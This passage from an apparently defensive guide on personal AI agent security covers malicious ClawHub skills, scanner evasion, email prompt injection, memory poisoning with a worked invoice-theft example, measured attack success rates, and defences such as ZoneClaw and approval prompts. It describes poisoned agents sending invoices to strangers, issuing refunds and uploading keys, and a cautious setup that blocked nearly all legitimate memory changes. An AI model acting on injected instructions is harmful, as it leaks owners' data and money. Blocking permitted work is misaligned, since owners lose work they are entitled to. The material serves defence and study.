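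Koi's first count is probably the best estimate of how much malware was on ClawHub in early February, because a researcher checked each finding. Malware now seems to be much rarer there, but the newer figures rely mostly on automatic verdicts.

### What ClawHub does about bad skills

In February, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and also uses a language model to examine the skill's whole folder. OpenClaw said ClawHub would approve skills judged harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones, block malicious ones and rescan everything daily.

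ClawHub has since added more scanners, including NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G., and its own system, ClawScan, weighs their findings. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the owner sees a status of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and a separate risk level for how much power the skill has. A Review status doesn't mean a skill is malicious. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku televisions that ClawHub rated suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer wrote it. The skill was genuine, but it could also receive commands in ways its author hadn't clearly disclosed.

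Anyone with an account can report a skill for hidden permission requirements, suspicious installation steps or impersonation. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how ClawHub can hide a skill during a review and ban its publisher.

### What scanners miss

A determined attacker can adjust a skill until the scanner passes it. The security company Trail of Bits built four malicious test skills and got past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and the marketplace skills.sh. The company's *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that three of the four took less than an hour in total. Some hid code in places the scanner didn't check, and one included an innocent explanation that the scanner's language model accepted. ClawHub now rejects compiled Python code, one of the file types involved, but it is harder to ban persuasive explanations.

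Scanners also look for different things. VirusTotal mostly recognizes harmful code, while SkillSpector looks for excessive permissions and misleading instructions. In the May data, VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, and SkillSpector flagged only 7%. Of the skills rated suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%.

Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scan results. The reviewers looked for any concern that deserved human review, a much broader standard than malware. The best of three scanners found 61% of the skills the reviewers considered worth flagging, and the worst found 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Pandey and colleagues read 140 skills that their own scanner had rated harmless and found no malware. A clean scan therefore makes malware less likely, but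 it is weaker evidence that the skill handles the owner's data carefully.

False alarms are also common. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) found that Cisco's scanner caught 91% of 80 malicious skills with its default settings but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones.

### A check in seven steps

An owner can do the quick checks first and stop as soon as she finds something she can't explain.

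1. Check the source. Look at what else the publisher has made and whether the name imitates a better-known one. Koi found 29 skills with names close to ClawHub's own. Popularity isn't good evidence of safety, as Cisco's test showed.
2. Compare the permissions with the job. A shopping list doesn't require access to email. Only 13% of the skills that Pandey and colleagues could check declared any tools, and on ClawHub 88% of the declarations left something out. The owner therefore has to work out from the files what the skill can do.
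3. Read all the instructions, including the reference files. The strongest warning sign is a demand to install another program first. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used this trick.
4. Read the scripts, including any that SKILL.md doesn't mention. An owner who can't read code should prefer skills without scripts. She should also be wary of skills that bring a plugin, which runs inside the gateway itself. In tests by Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, malicious plugins succeeded every time on platforms without extra protection, whichever model the agent used.
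5. List the network destinations and what the skill sends to each. Koi found a supposed weather skill that sent the contents of the agent's credentials file to an outside address.
6. Try the skill in a sandbox, using a test agent with made-up files and no real accounts. Check which commands it runs, which files it changes and what it tries to connect to.
7. Install exactly the version that passed, and don't let it update automatically. Before a later update, read what has changed.

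The trial run is worth the effort. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave a model sandbox records as well as the skill's files, its F1 score rose from 0.70 to 0.85. F1 combines the share of malicious skills the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. But an uneventful run doesn't prove that a skill is safe. Half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' study could apparently run shell commands, yet only about one in twelve did so during the test.

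### Checking a harmless skill and a suspect one

Suppose the owner is considering the shopping-list skill and another that promises to summarize online videos.

| Step | Shopping lists | Video summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Publisher with several older skills | New account, and a name close to a popular skill's |
| Permissions | Recipes and one folder | None declared |
| Instructions | Four steps that match the description | Demands a helper program from a file-sharing site |
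| Scripts | Twenty lines of arithmetic | Opens the file where the agent keeps its logins |
| Network destinations | None | An address that has nothing to do with videos |
| Trial run | Saves a correct list and changes nothing else | Not run |
| Version | Installs the one she checked | Not installed |

She could reject the video skill at the third step without understanding any code. The helper program isn't in the skill's folder, so a scanner that examines only the folder can't inspect it. The shopping-list skill passes, but she should still check the first few lists herself, because the nut list may be incomplete.

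### Skills that change after installation

Pinning a skill's version keeps the files in its folder the same, but the skill may also fetch and run content from the internet while in use. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills did this, including 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. Whoever controls that content can change it after the owner's check, and another scan of the folder may not detect the change. An owner should reject a skill that gets its instructions this way.

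Scripts often depend on other people's software packages too. In Pandey and colleagues' study, 99% of the 2,871 skills with such dependencies had at least one without a fixed version, so a later installation could bring in different code. The owner can write exact version numbers into her copy of the skill.

The agent itself can also change a skill. Truong-Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which hostile instructions led an agent to add code to a harmless skill it had already installed. Giving the agent read-only access to its skills folder prevents this.

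## Protecting the agent from hostile text

An owner can't check every email and web page before her agent reads it, as she can check a skill before installing it. Anyone who knows her email address can send text to the model, and the model may follow instructions in that text. This can lead to one unwanted action, or to repeated ones if the agent saves the text in its notes.

### Why a model confuses text with instructions

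An ordinary email program can display a message that says "delete this folder" without deleting anything, because it keeps its commands apart from the text it displays. A language model has no such separation. The harness joins the standing instructions, the memory files, the owner's request and the opened email into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it.

The harness marks where the owner's message ends and a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give the owner's words priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, as a strong tendency, and some texts still override it. Niu and colleagues compare the context window to a computer that gives programs no private memory, so any program can overwrite another's data.

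The agent can't ignore every instruction in an email either, because its owner may want it to follow some of them. If she writes "Do whatever the plumber needs before Thursday", the agent has to act on the plumber's email. It has to judge which requests she would agree to, and an attacker can make a request sound like one of those. According to Penligent, OpenAI said in guidance from March 2026 that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or manipulating people with a plausible story. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

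### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An injection is most dangerous when the same agent can read private data, receive text from strangers and send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three abilities can find a private file and send it to the attacker without further help.

Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. An agent that plans trips from public websites reads a lot of untrusted text but has nothing private to leak. An agent that sorts tax records and never opens mail or web pages doesn't receive a stranger's instructions. And an agent that reads mail but can't send messages or open web pages has no way to pass anything on. Web pages have to be blocked too because the address an agent requests can contain private data. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can also fill in forms, click buttons and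 download files, and that an attacker who influences it can use all of these.

Most personal agents can read private data, receive text from strangers and send data out, because answering mail requires all three. Removing an agent's ability to send data out doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, since a misled agent can still delete files or recommend a dishonest seller.

### One email from the inbox to an unwanted action

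Suppose the owner's agent reads her new mail every morning and answers routine questions. A stranger posing as a supplier sends her what looks like a normal business letter, but it contains a request for her recent invoices that is meant for the agent.

The harness adds the email to the context window. The gateway's pairing check doesn't cover emails. The model wrongly treats the email's request as part of its task and outputs a tool call that searches the mailbox for invoices. The call has the right format and the agent is allowed to read mail, so the harness runs it. The model then outputs a second call to send a reply with the invoices attached. If the owner allows routine replies without approval, the harness sends it. Her morning summary may mention only that the agent answered a supplier.

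Several defences could have prevented this. The model could have ignored the request, or a filter could have flagged the email. The harness could have blocked attachments to an unknown address or shown the owner the draft.

### How a false note outlasts the attack

An attacker can also target the agent's memory. Suppose that on Monday the stranger emails a false claim about who routinely receives copies of the owner's invoices, without requesting anything yet. The agent finishes its work and saves the claim as a useful fact.

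On Tuesday the harness starts a new session without Monday's conversation, but it loads the memory file, which now contains the false routine alongside facts the owner stated herself. On Friday she asks the agent to send an invoice to a client, and the agent also sends a copy to the stranger. The client receives the right invoice, so the owner has little reason to suspect anything. A filter that examined only Friday's messages would find nothing hostile in them, and deleting Monday's email would no longer help.

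*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a harmless note to measure how much text in memory influences an agent. The note said that written reports should include a short section on risks and assumptions. GPT-5.5 worked on 30 office tasks that didn't ask for such a section. It added one in 14 tasks with the note and in none without it. When the user's request ruled out the section, the model always left it out. When a general policy in memory ruled out unrequested additions instead, the section still appeared in four tasks. The owner's direct instructions can therefore override a false note, but she has to know what to rule out.

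### How often poisoned memory works

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested a live OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini, with access to Gmail, files and a test account at the payment company Stripe. Their 12 scenarios included emailing a passport scan to an outsider, refunding all recent payments and deleting the agent's own working folder. They planted false content in the agent's memory, in identity files such as USER.md and AGENTS.md, or in a skill. They then sent a request that could trigger the harm, usually in a new session. For comparison, they sent the same kinds of request to an unpoisoned agent. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table shows the average success rates over five runs.

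| Where the false content was | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (unpoisoned agent) | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| Memory | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity files | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% | 68.3% |

In one memory case, the agent's memory held a false record that the owner regularly issued refunds. When a later message referred to the usual refunds, the agent issued them all without asking. In an identity case, a false backup address in USER.md led the agent to upload its access keys there. Opus 4.6 did better than the other models partly because it refused a quarter of the attempts to change MEMORY.md, while the others accepted nearly all. Once a false record was in that file, every model acted on it in at least 80% of cases.

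These numbers don't show how often an attack through a stranger's email would succeed. Wang and colleagues planted the false notes by instructing the agent over Telegram, much as an owner would, so they didn't test whether hostile text in an email would get into memory. Half of the memory cases also took place within a single conversation.

Ma and colleagues included that step. Their attacker could only write emails, chat posts, forum posts and marketplace listings, which the agent read while doing a legitimate job. The researchers then started a new agent with the old one's memory files but none of its conversation, and gave it a harmless task. In two scenarios, the attack succeeded if the agent sent the attacker an extra copy of an email or chat message. In the other two, it succeeded if the agent took its answer from the attacker's source instead of the official one. Across four models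 with no defence, 372 of 480 attempts (78%) succeeded.

Niu and colleagues found larger differences between models. Their 406-task benchmark, SafeClawArena, runs real agent software in containers with a simulated Google account. In 60 tasks, they planted content through documents, skills, routine work or changed settings, restarted the gateway and then held a harmless conversation with the agent. With OpenClaw, the attack success rate was 10% for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 53% and 78% for two Gemini and two GPT models. In another 100 tasks, the agent had to read a document containing hostile instructions, and the rate was 17% for Opus 4.6 and between 58% and 67% for the others.

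The success rates for planted content probably overstate harm somewhat, because they seem to include text that survived the restart without changing the agent's behavior. For Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with more process separation, the rate was 18%, but the average security score was 0.93 out of 1. The scoring formula gives 0.93 if the text survived in every case counted as a success but never influenced the conversation.

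None of the three studies tested the newest models. They also seem to have used OpenClaw without the origin labels that now keep untrusted notes out of long-term memory, so they don't show how well a current installation would do.

### Training the model

Some defences depend on the model's judgment, while others still work after an attacker has misled the model. Training is the first kind, and it has improved quickly in 2026. The table shows results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

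| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer, one attempt | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
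| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.94% |

The first two rows come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card from April. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from OpenAI's August update. In an indirect attack, the instructions are in an email, web page or other material that a tool returns. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. The indirect figures matter more for a personal agent. Because the two companies use different tests, the table doesn't show whose model is safer.

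These figures are for slightly older models than Opus 5.5, which Claude Duet uses, and GPT-6 Astra, which dots launched with. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on an external test of indirect injection. But the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A false note in an agent's memory that the owner has approved something is such a claim, so resistance to hostile web pages may not fully protect against poisoned memory.

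A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If attacks had a 2.3% chance of success in each browser scenario, a test with 129 scenarios would still end with no successes about 5% of the time. Real attackers may also use methods that the test doesn't include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

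An always-on agent that reads every email also gives attackers many chances. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports that the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 on computer tasks rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% after 25. Some scenarios therefore seem to resist repeated attacks, but many attacks that fail at first eventually work.

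Better training barely inconveniences the owner, though stronger models usually cost more per token. Even so, a cheap model is a poor choice for heartbeats in which the agent reads mail.

### Filtering what comes in

An input filter checks text before the model acts on it or the agent saves it. In Vachhani's figures for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Niu and colleagues examined SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with more built-in defences. On the tasks its input filter should have helped with, attacks succeeded only 6 percentage points less often than on OpenClaw. Its memory audit, which includes saved versions so that changes can be undone, made a difference of 1 point. The SeClaw figures are averages over five models, and the two platforms also differ in other ways.

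Ma and colleagues compared several defences using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column of the table shows how often the agent completed the owner's task in the email and chat scenarios.

| Defence | Extra email copy (of 30) | Extra chat copy (of 30) | False source (of 60) | Owner's tasks completed (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 28 | 48 | 59 |
| Monitor for memory changes | 8 | 26 | 48 | 56 |
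| Second run without the owner's request | 18 | 27 | 52 | 59 |
| Guard for tool calls | 0 | 28 | 44 | 50 |
| Separate reader and actor | 1 | 22 | 37 | 52 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

The memory monitor stopped many of the email attacks but few of the others. A false routine or source can look like ordinary business information, which leaves the monitor little to flag. The second run tests what a model would do without the owner's request. If the result matches the action the agent is about to take, outside text probably prompted that action. This check made almost no difference overall. Ma and colleagues developed ZoneClaw and adapted the competing defences themselves, so the original versions might do better.

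Wang and colleagues tried a stricter approach, telling the agent to be careful about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. The share of harmful changes it accepted fell from 87% to 5% on average, but the share of legitimate ones fell from 100% to about 6%. The models held back nearly all changes instead of distinguishing the harmful ones. The owner can still approve legitimate changes, but she would have to approve almost everything she wants her agent to remember.

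### Marking where text came from

ZoneClaw lets the agent remember a stranger's claim without acting on it. It divides memory into three zones. The first contains policies written by the user, which no part of the agent can change. The second contains trusted facts and procedures, and the third contains claims from outside and their sources.

Four processes share the work. A planner breaks down the owner's request, and an executor carries it out. Both use only the policies and the trusted zone. An observer reads emails and web pages and writes what it finds into the untrusted zone, but can't send anything. A gatekeeper can move a claim into the trusted zone after checking it against the policies and the facts already there.

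In the invoice example, the observer would record Monday's false routine as a claim from the stranger's email. The gatekeeper would find no trusted evidence for it and leave it where it is. On Friday the executor wouldn't see the claim and would send the invoice only to the client.

With ZoneClaw, 6 of 480 attacks succeeded across the four models, compared with 372 without a defence. All six were against GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.7-Plus, and none against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5. The agent completed the owner's task in 458 of the 480 trials. With Sonnet 4.6, it completed slightly fewer email and chat tasks than the undefended agent. Some failures came from the handover between planner and executor. Passing work from one process to the next also takes time.

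When Ma and colleagues gave the gatekeeper three harmless facts in the same form as the attacker's email, it promoted all three to trusted memory in each of 30 trials. It promoted none of the malicious claims in another 30 trials. Removing the gatekeeper's checks weakened the protection. When the researchers kept the zones but copied every claim into trusted memory, half of the email and chat attacks succeeded. When they kept the gatekeeper but removed its cross-check, most false claims became trusted, although few led to a harmful action.

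Two attacks by researchers who knew how ZoneClaw worked also failed in all 30 trials. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because both attacks used the same email scenario and model. The prototype also relies on instructions, tool settings and checks in the harness instead of access controls in the operating system. The tests started with clean memory, so an owner who adopts such a system later would first have to check her existing notes.

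OpenClaw's origin labels follow a similar idea but are stricter, because they keep an untrusted note out of long-term memory even if the owner's notes support it. This makes attacks harder but also keeps out more useful facts.

### Separating the reader from the actor

In a simpler design, one agent reads untrusted text and passes a short structured summary to a second agent that can act. The first agent has no powerful tools, so a hostile email can't make it send anything. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, this design reduced successful email attacks from 21 to 1 but chat attacks only from 28 to 22. The system also completed seven fewer of the owner's email and chat tasks.

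Summaries did not stop every attack. If an email contains a false routine, a correct summary of the email also contains it. The second agent never sees the original wording but may still believe the claim, so the summary has to identify who made it.

Separating only the software processes helps much less. NemoClaw runs the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts, but the same model still reads the hostile text and chooses the actions. In SafeClawArena, attacks on NemoClaw succeeded 51.7% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% on OpenClaw.

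### Limiting what goes out

Limits on outgoing data can prevent harm even when the model follows a hostile instruction. According to Penligent, OpenAI's March guidance takes this approach to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. For example, the harness can refuse to send attachments to unknown addresses or allow connections only to certain websites.

On SafeClawArena's tasks about leaked credentials, SeClaw's check for leaks lowered the average attack success rate to 30.5%, from 42.6% on OpenClaw. Some of these leaks are partial, as when an agent hides a database password in its reply but leaves another access key in a log.

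The tool-call guard in the table above stopped every email attack, but with it the agent completed only 20 of 30 email tasks, down from 29. Chat attacks worked as often as before. The guard derived its limits partly from the agent's memory files, so a false routine in those files may have made the extra chat message look legitimate.

Data can also leak through an approved domain, as it did in a case VentureBeat describes. If the approved list includes a large file-sharing service, the agent can send files to anyone with an account there, unless the rule also checks whose account receives them.

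Read-only access has a similar gap. If a dot saves a false claim in its notes during research, that claim may affect a later task in which the dot is allowed to send messages.

### Asking the owner

An approval rule can stop an action even if the model, the filter and the memory labels have all failed. The harness has to enforce it, because a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. Wang and colleagues added instructions to Sonnet 4.5's AGENTS.md, including one to confirm before acting on outside systems, but attacks through poisoned memory still succeeded 55% of the time.

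A checklist that the agent goes through before each action worked better. The agent checks, among other things, whether the owner intended the action and whether she can undo it. With the checklist, the attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 17.5% for poisoned memory and from 85.4% to 9.2% for poisoned identity files. For malicious skills it was still 63.8%, because their scripts can act without the model's involvement. The harness also had to load the checklist at the start of each session, since agents rarely used it otherwise. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the checklist delayed or blocked.

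Owners don't always notice a bad request. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, and a hostile email can lead to a command that looks much more ordinary. Simon Willison has objected to making ordinary users watch for injections, according to VentureBeat. A good approval prompt should therefore point out what is unusual, such as a new recipient, and list every address, including blind copies. In the invoice example, a prompt that showed only the client's name would have hidden the attack.

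Approval also can't prevent harm from actions that don't require it. If poisoned memory sends the agent to a false source, the agent may read it without asking and give the owner a wrong answer.

### A short procedure for an owner

1. List what each agent can read and where it can send things. If one agent has private data, untrusted text and a way out, remove one of them or divide the work between two agents. A reader agent doesn't need access to past invoices or the ability to send.
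2. Use a strong model for every job that involves mail or web pages, including heartbeats.
3. Require approval for messages to new recipients, attachments and payments. Send a test message with a blind copy to a second address of your own, and check that the prompt shows it.
4. Make AGENTS.md and SOUL.md read-only for the agent. It still needs to write to its memory files, so check those once a week for unfamiliar recipients, links, permissions and routines. Compare new entries with their sources.
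5. Test the memory with something harmless. Send the agent an invented fact from an unknown address, such as a false closing time for a local library, and have it summarize the message. Then start a new session and ask about the library. The agent should say that the closing time came from an unconfirmed email, or not use it at all. Delete the fact afterwards.
6. Repeat the test after changing the model or updating the harness. In SafeClawArena, moving from OpenClaw to the more heavily protected SeClaw lowered GPT-5.4's success rate for hostile documents from 61% to 26% but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 58% to 71%.

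## How agents exchange messages

Some of the text an agent reads comes from other agents. A friend's agent might suggest a date for dinner, and strangers' agents post on Moltbook all day. The table compares four routes these messages can take.

| Route | Who can write | Who reads | How the system checks identity | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents of one owner | The main agent and its sub-agents | The same agents | No check, because one harness starts them all | Usually only the result |
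| Direct messages between different owners' agents | Anyone the receiving side lets in | The other agent, and perhaps its owner | A login, or just an email address or phone number | Depends on the harness |
| Public posts on Moltbook | Any program with an agent's key | Anyone, including people | The owner claims the account, and the agent may have to solve a puzzle | Every post, if she visits the site |
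| Lessons pooled by Meta | Each user's Muse | Meta | The lessons come from Meta's own machines | Unclear |

Sub-agents are the most closed of these. In an example from the radio station WFMD, the Meta AI chatbot can plan a family trip to Florida by having one sub-agent draft the itinerary while another compares Orlando with the Keys. No outsider can write to either sub-agent directly, but a hotel's false claim about its beach can still end up in a sub-agent's report. The owner would have to check the logs, if the harness keeps them, to find out why the finished itinerary recommends that hotel.

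### What the Agent2Agent protocol specifies

Agents with different owners usually run in different harnesses, so they need a common message format. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that provides one. It standardizes how one agent gives work to another, whereas MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 followed on March 12, 2026. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), this version renamed so many fields that almost every guide from 2025 is now wrong in its details.

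An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists the goal of letting agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. If the owner's agent arranges a dinner with her friend Tom through his agent, it sees the answers Tom's agent sends but not his calendar. A2A defines four kinds of object to support this cooperation.

| Object | Contents | In the dinner example |
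|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The agent's name, skills and addresses, and how to log in | Tom's agent can suggest dates for meals |
| Message | Text, files, links or structured data | A question about Thursday and Friday |
| Task | An ID, the current state, the history and any results | Finding a date |
| Artifact | What the task produced | The date and time of the dinner |

A simplified exchange could go like this:

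1. The owner's harness downloads the card of Tom's agent from a fixed path on its website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card is public, but sending a message normally requires a login.
2. Her agent sends its question:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Is Tom free for dinner on Thursday or Friday?" }]
  }
}
```

3. Tom's agent opens a task, sets its state to "working" and checks his calendar. If Tom wants to approve all appointments, his agent asks him now. A2A doesn't cover that step, so the owner's agent sees only that the task is still in progress.
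4. Tom can come on Thursday, but his agent needs a time. It changes the state to "input required":

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "dinner-42",
    "contextId": "c-7",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-2",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{ "text": "Thursday works. 7 or 8 p.m.?" }]
      }
    }
  }
}
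```

5. The owner's agent answers "8 p.m." and includes the task ID, so that Tom's agent can match the answer to the question.
6. Tom's agent returns an artifact with the date and time and sets the state to "completed". The task is now closed. Another message to it produces an error, so moving the dinner to Friday takes a new task.

The label `ROLE_USER` in the first message marks the side making the request. Tom's harness must not treat this "user" as Tom, or the owner's agent could give Tom's agent orders.

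A slow reply from Tom can also make the connection time out. By default, the request stays open until the task ends or needs input, and it will probably time out first if Tom doesn't look at his phone for three hours. The owner's agent can instead ask for an immediate reply and check the task's state later, or register a web address where Tom's agent reports changes. Ghumare advises the recipient to check that each report belongs to a task it created, and to expect some reports to arrive twice, because a duplicate could otherwise add the same dinner to the calendar again.

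The official A2A library for the Go programming language, listed on pkg.go.dev, has separate errors for callers without a valid login and callers without permission for a particular operation. Tom could therefore let the owner's agent suggest dates but not cancel them. A valid login shows only who holds the credentials, not whether Tom wants to have dinner. A card on an unfamiliar website may not belong to Tom's agent, but the owner can avoid this problem by getting the address from Tom himself.

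### Instinct and Muse in group chats, emails and calls

More than 150 organizations support A2A, but it's unclear whether any of the consumer agents use it to reach one another. The agents can also use the same channels as people.

Instinct already arranges dinners with friends, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* explains that a user can add the agent to a group chat, where the others can try it without their own invitation. If two of the friends have Instinct, the company could let their agents compare calendars directly, because it runs both. It isn't clear whether it does this or the agent just writes to the friends. This matters to users because they can read a group chat but might never see an exchange between two agents.

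Muse's code reportedly contains a feature called "Trusted Network". The name suggests a way for the agents of selected people to contact each other, but as of early December there is no clear sign that Meta has launched it. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes each agent's machine as closed to other people's agents.

Muse can still take part in conversations with other people. On November 24, Meta began adding it to Instagram's direct messages in a few countries, including the United States and the UK. OhMyGeek!'s *Muse ahora está en Instagram* (2026) reports that users can call on it in a group by typing @Muse, for example to summarize the discussion or help plan a meeting. They can have Muse ask for permission before every action, or only before it shares information or makes important changes. Asking before every action makes sense for an owner who has connected her mailbox, since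 Muse could otherwise send a summary meant for her to the whole group.

Muse can also have its own email address, so an owner can copy it on a conversation without giving it access to her whole mailbox. Paying subscribers can have it phone businesses. UA.News' *Meta adds company-calling feature to Muse* describes a call to a car dealership in which Muse said it was calling on behalf of its user and mentioned that it was keeping a transcript, but didn't directly identify itself as an AI. If the dealership also uses an agent to answer its phone, the two agents may arrange an appointment without either one establishing whether it is talking to a person or an AI.

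### How an agent joins Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of topic communities called submolts. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to write. Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026. An agent joins as follows:

1. The owner sends her agent a link to Moltbook's instruction file, with a request to follow it.
2. The agent reads the file. In the launch version, commands in the file saved it and three related files in the agent's skills folder.
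3. The agent registers and receives an access key and a claim link.
4. The owner opens the link, confirms her email address and posts a verification code on X. This ties the account to a person.
5. The agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. On each visit it checks its notifications, answers comments, reads new posts and votes. The interval was at least four hours at launch, and Moltbook now recommends 30 minutes.
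6. To publish a post, the agent sends a title, the text and the name of a submolt, along with its key.

The owner doesn't have to approve each post, but she can still choose the topics or dictate the text. In February, however, an owner had to consent before her agent could start a private conversation, according to Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026).

In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) pointed out a danger in the original checklist entry, which had agents download a fresh file from moltbook.com at every visit and follow its instructions. If the site's owner had turned dishonest or an intruder had changed the file, every agent with the entry could have received the new instructions within hours.

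### The reverse CAPTCHA

At first, Moltbook had no way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. The researcher from Tenable used Claude Code to build a small program for posting, registered several accounts and joined the discussions, apparently without anyone noticing.

Later in February, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep people out. Before a post appears, the site can require the answer to a lobster-themed math problem written in garbled text. A language model can solve it within the short time limit, but a person usually can't.

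But a person can write a script that has a language model solve the puzzle and then posts the person's own text. Passing the test shows that the sender had access to a model, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the post. Similarly, the claim process links the account to someone's email and X accounts but doesn't show how much that person controls.

Exame's *Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents on October 1, but only 214,000 (7.3%) had been claimed, meaning verified and linked to a person. Both totals come from Moltbook itself, include inactive accounts, and had grown by less than 4% since early June. Exame also found three accounts that posted about every three minutes, although the public limit is one post every 30 minutes. Some accounts may be exempt, or the site may not enforce the limit.

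Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, 2026, for an undisclosed sum, and the Moltbook team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Muse.

### The exposed database

Three days after the launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Schlicht had publicly said that AI wrote all of the site's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces the problem to one missing setting.

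Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that provides ready-made databases for websites. Each visitor's browser received a Supabase key along with the site's code. This is normal, and the key is harmless as long as the database has rules about which rows each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave every visitor access to the whole database. When the researchers asked for a few rows from the table of agents, the database returned the secret keys of the site's best-known accounts. They then worked out the names of other tables from its error messages and found about 4.75 million exposed records.

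| Exposed data | Amount | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' access keys | 1.5 million | Post and send messages as any agent |
| Email addresses | About 35,000 | Identify or contact people who expected privacy |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them, and use any passwords or keys in them |
| Public posts | All | Change the text that other agents would read |

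Most of the email addresses didn't belong to people with agents on the site. The total includes 29,631 from people who signed up for early access to a product for developers.

In some of the private conversations, agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's services in plain text. An intruder could have used those keys at their owners' expense, even though OpenAI's systems had no flaw. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of an attacker who uses a stolen Moltbook key to take over a popular agent and have it promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency.

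The database also listed about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as concluding that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots." But the average probably doesn't describe a typical owner. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so a simple script could create a million accounts, and many accounts may never have been claimed by an owner. The ratio is good evidence that 1.5 million was a poor measure of the site's size, but weaker evidence about who wrote the posts.

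Moltbook needed several attempts and just under three hours to fix the problem. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC on January 31, and by 23:29 Moltbook had secured the tables with agents' keys and owners' details. It secured the private messages at 00:13. The researchers then found that they could still edit posts, and replaced the text of one to demonstrate this. Moltbook blocked those edits at 00:44, and at 01:00 it secured the last tables, including the one with the developers' email addresses.

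Wiz deleted the data it had accessed. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so others could have found it too. Moltbook went offline for a time and replaced all the agents' keys, which made any stolen copies useless on the site. It couldn't replace the OpenAI keys that agents had sent in messages, so the owners had to do that themselves, if they knew the keys had been sent.

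### Lessons that Muse agents pass to Meta

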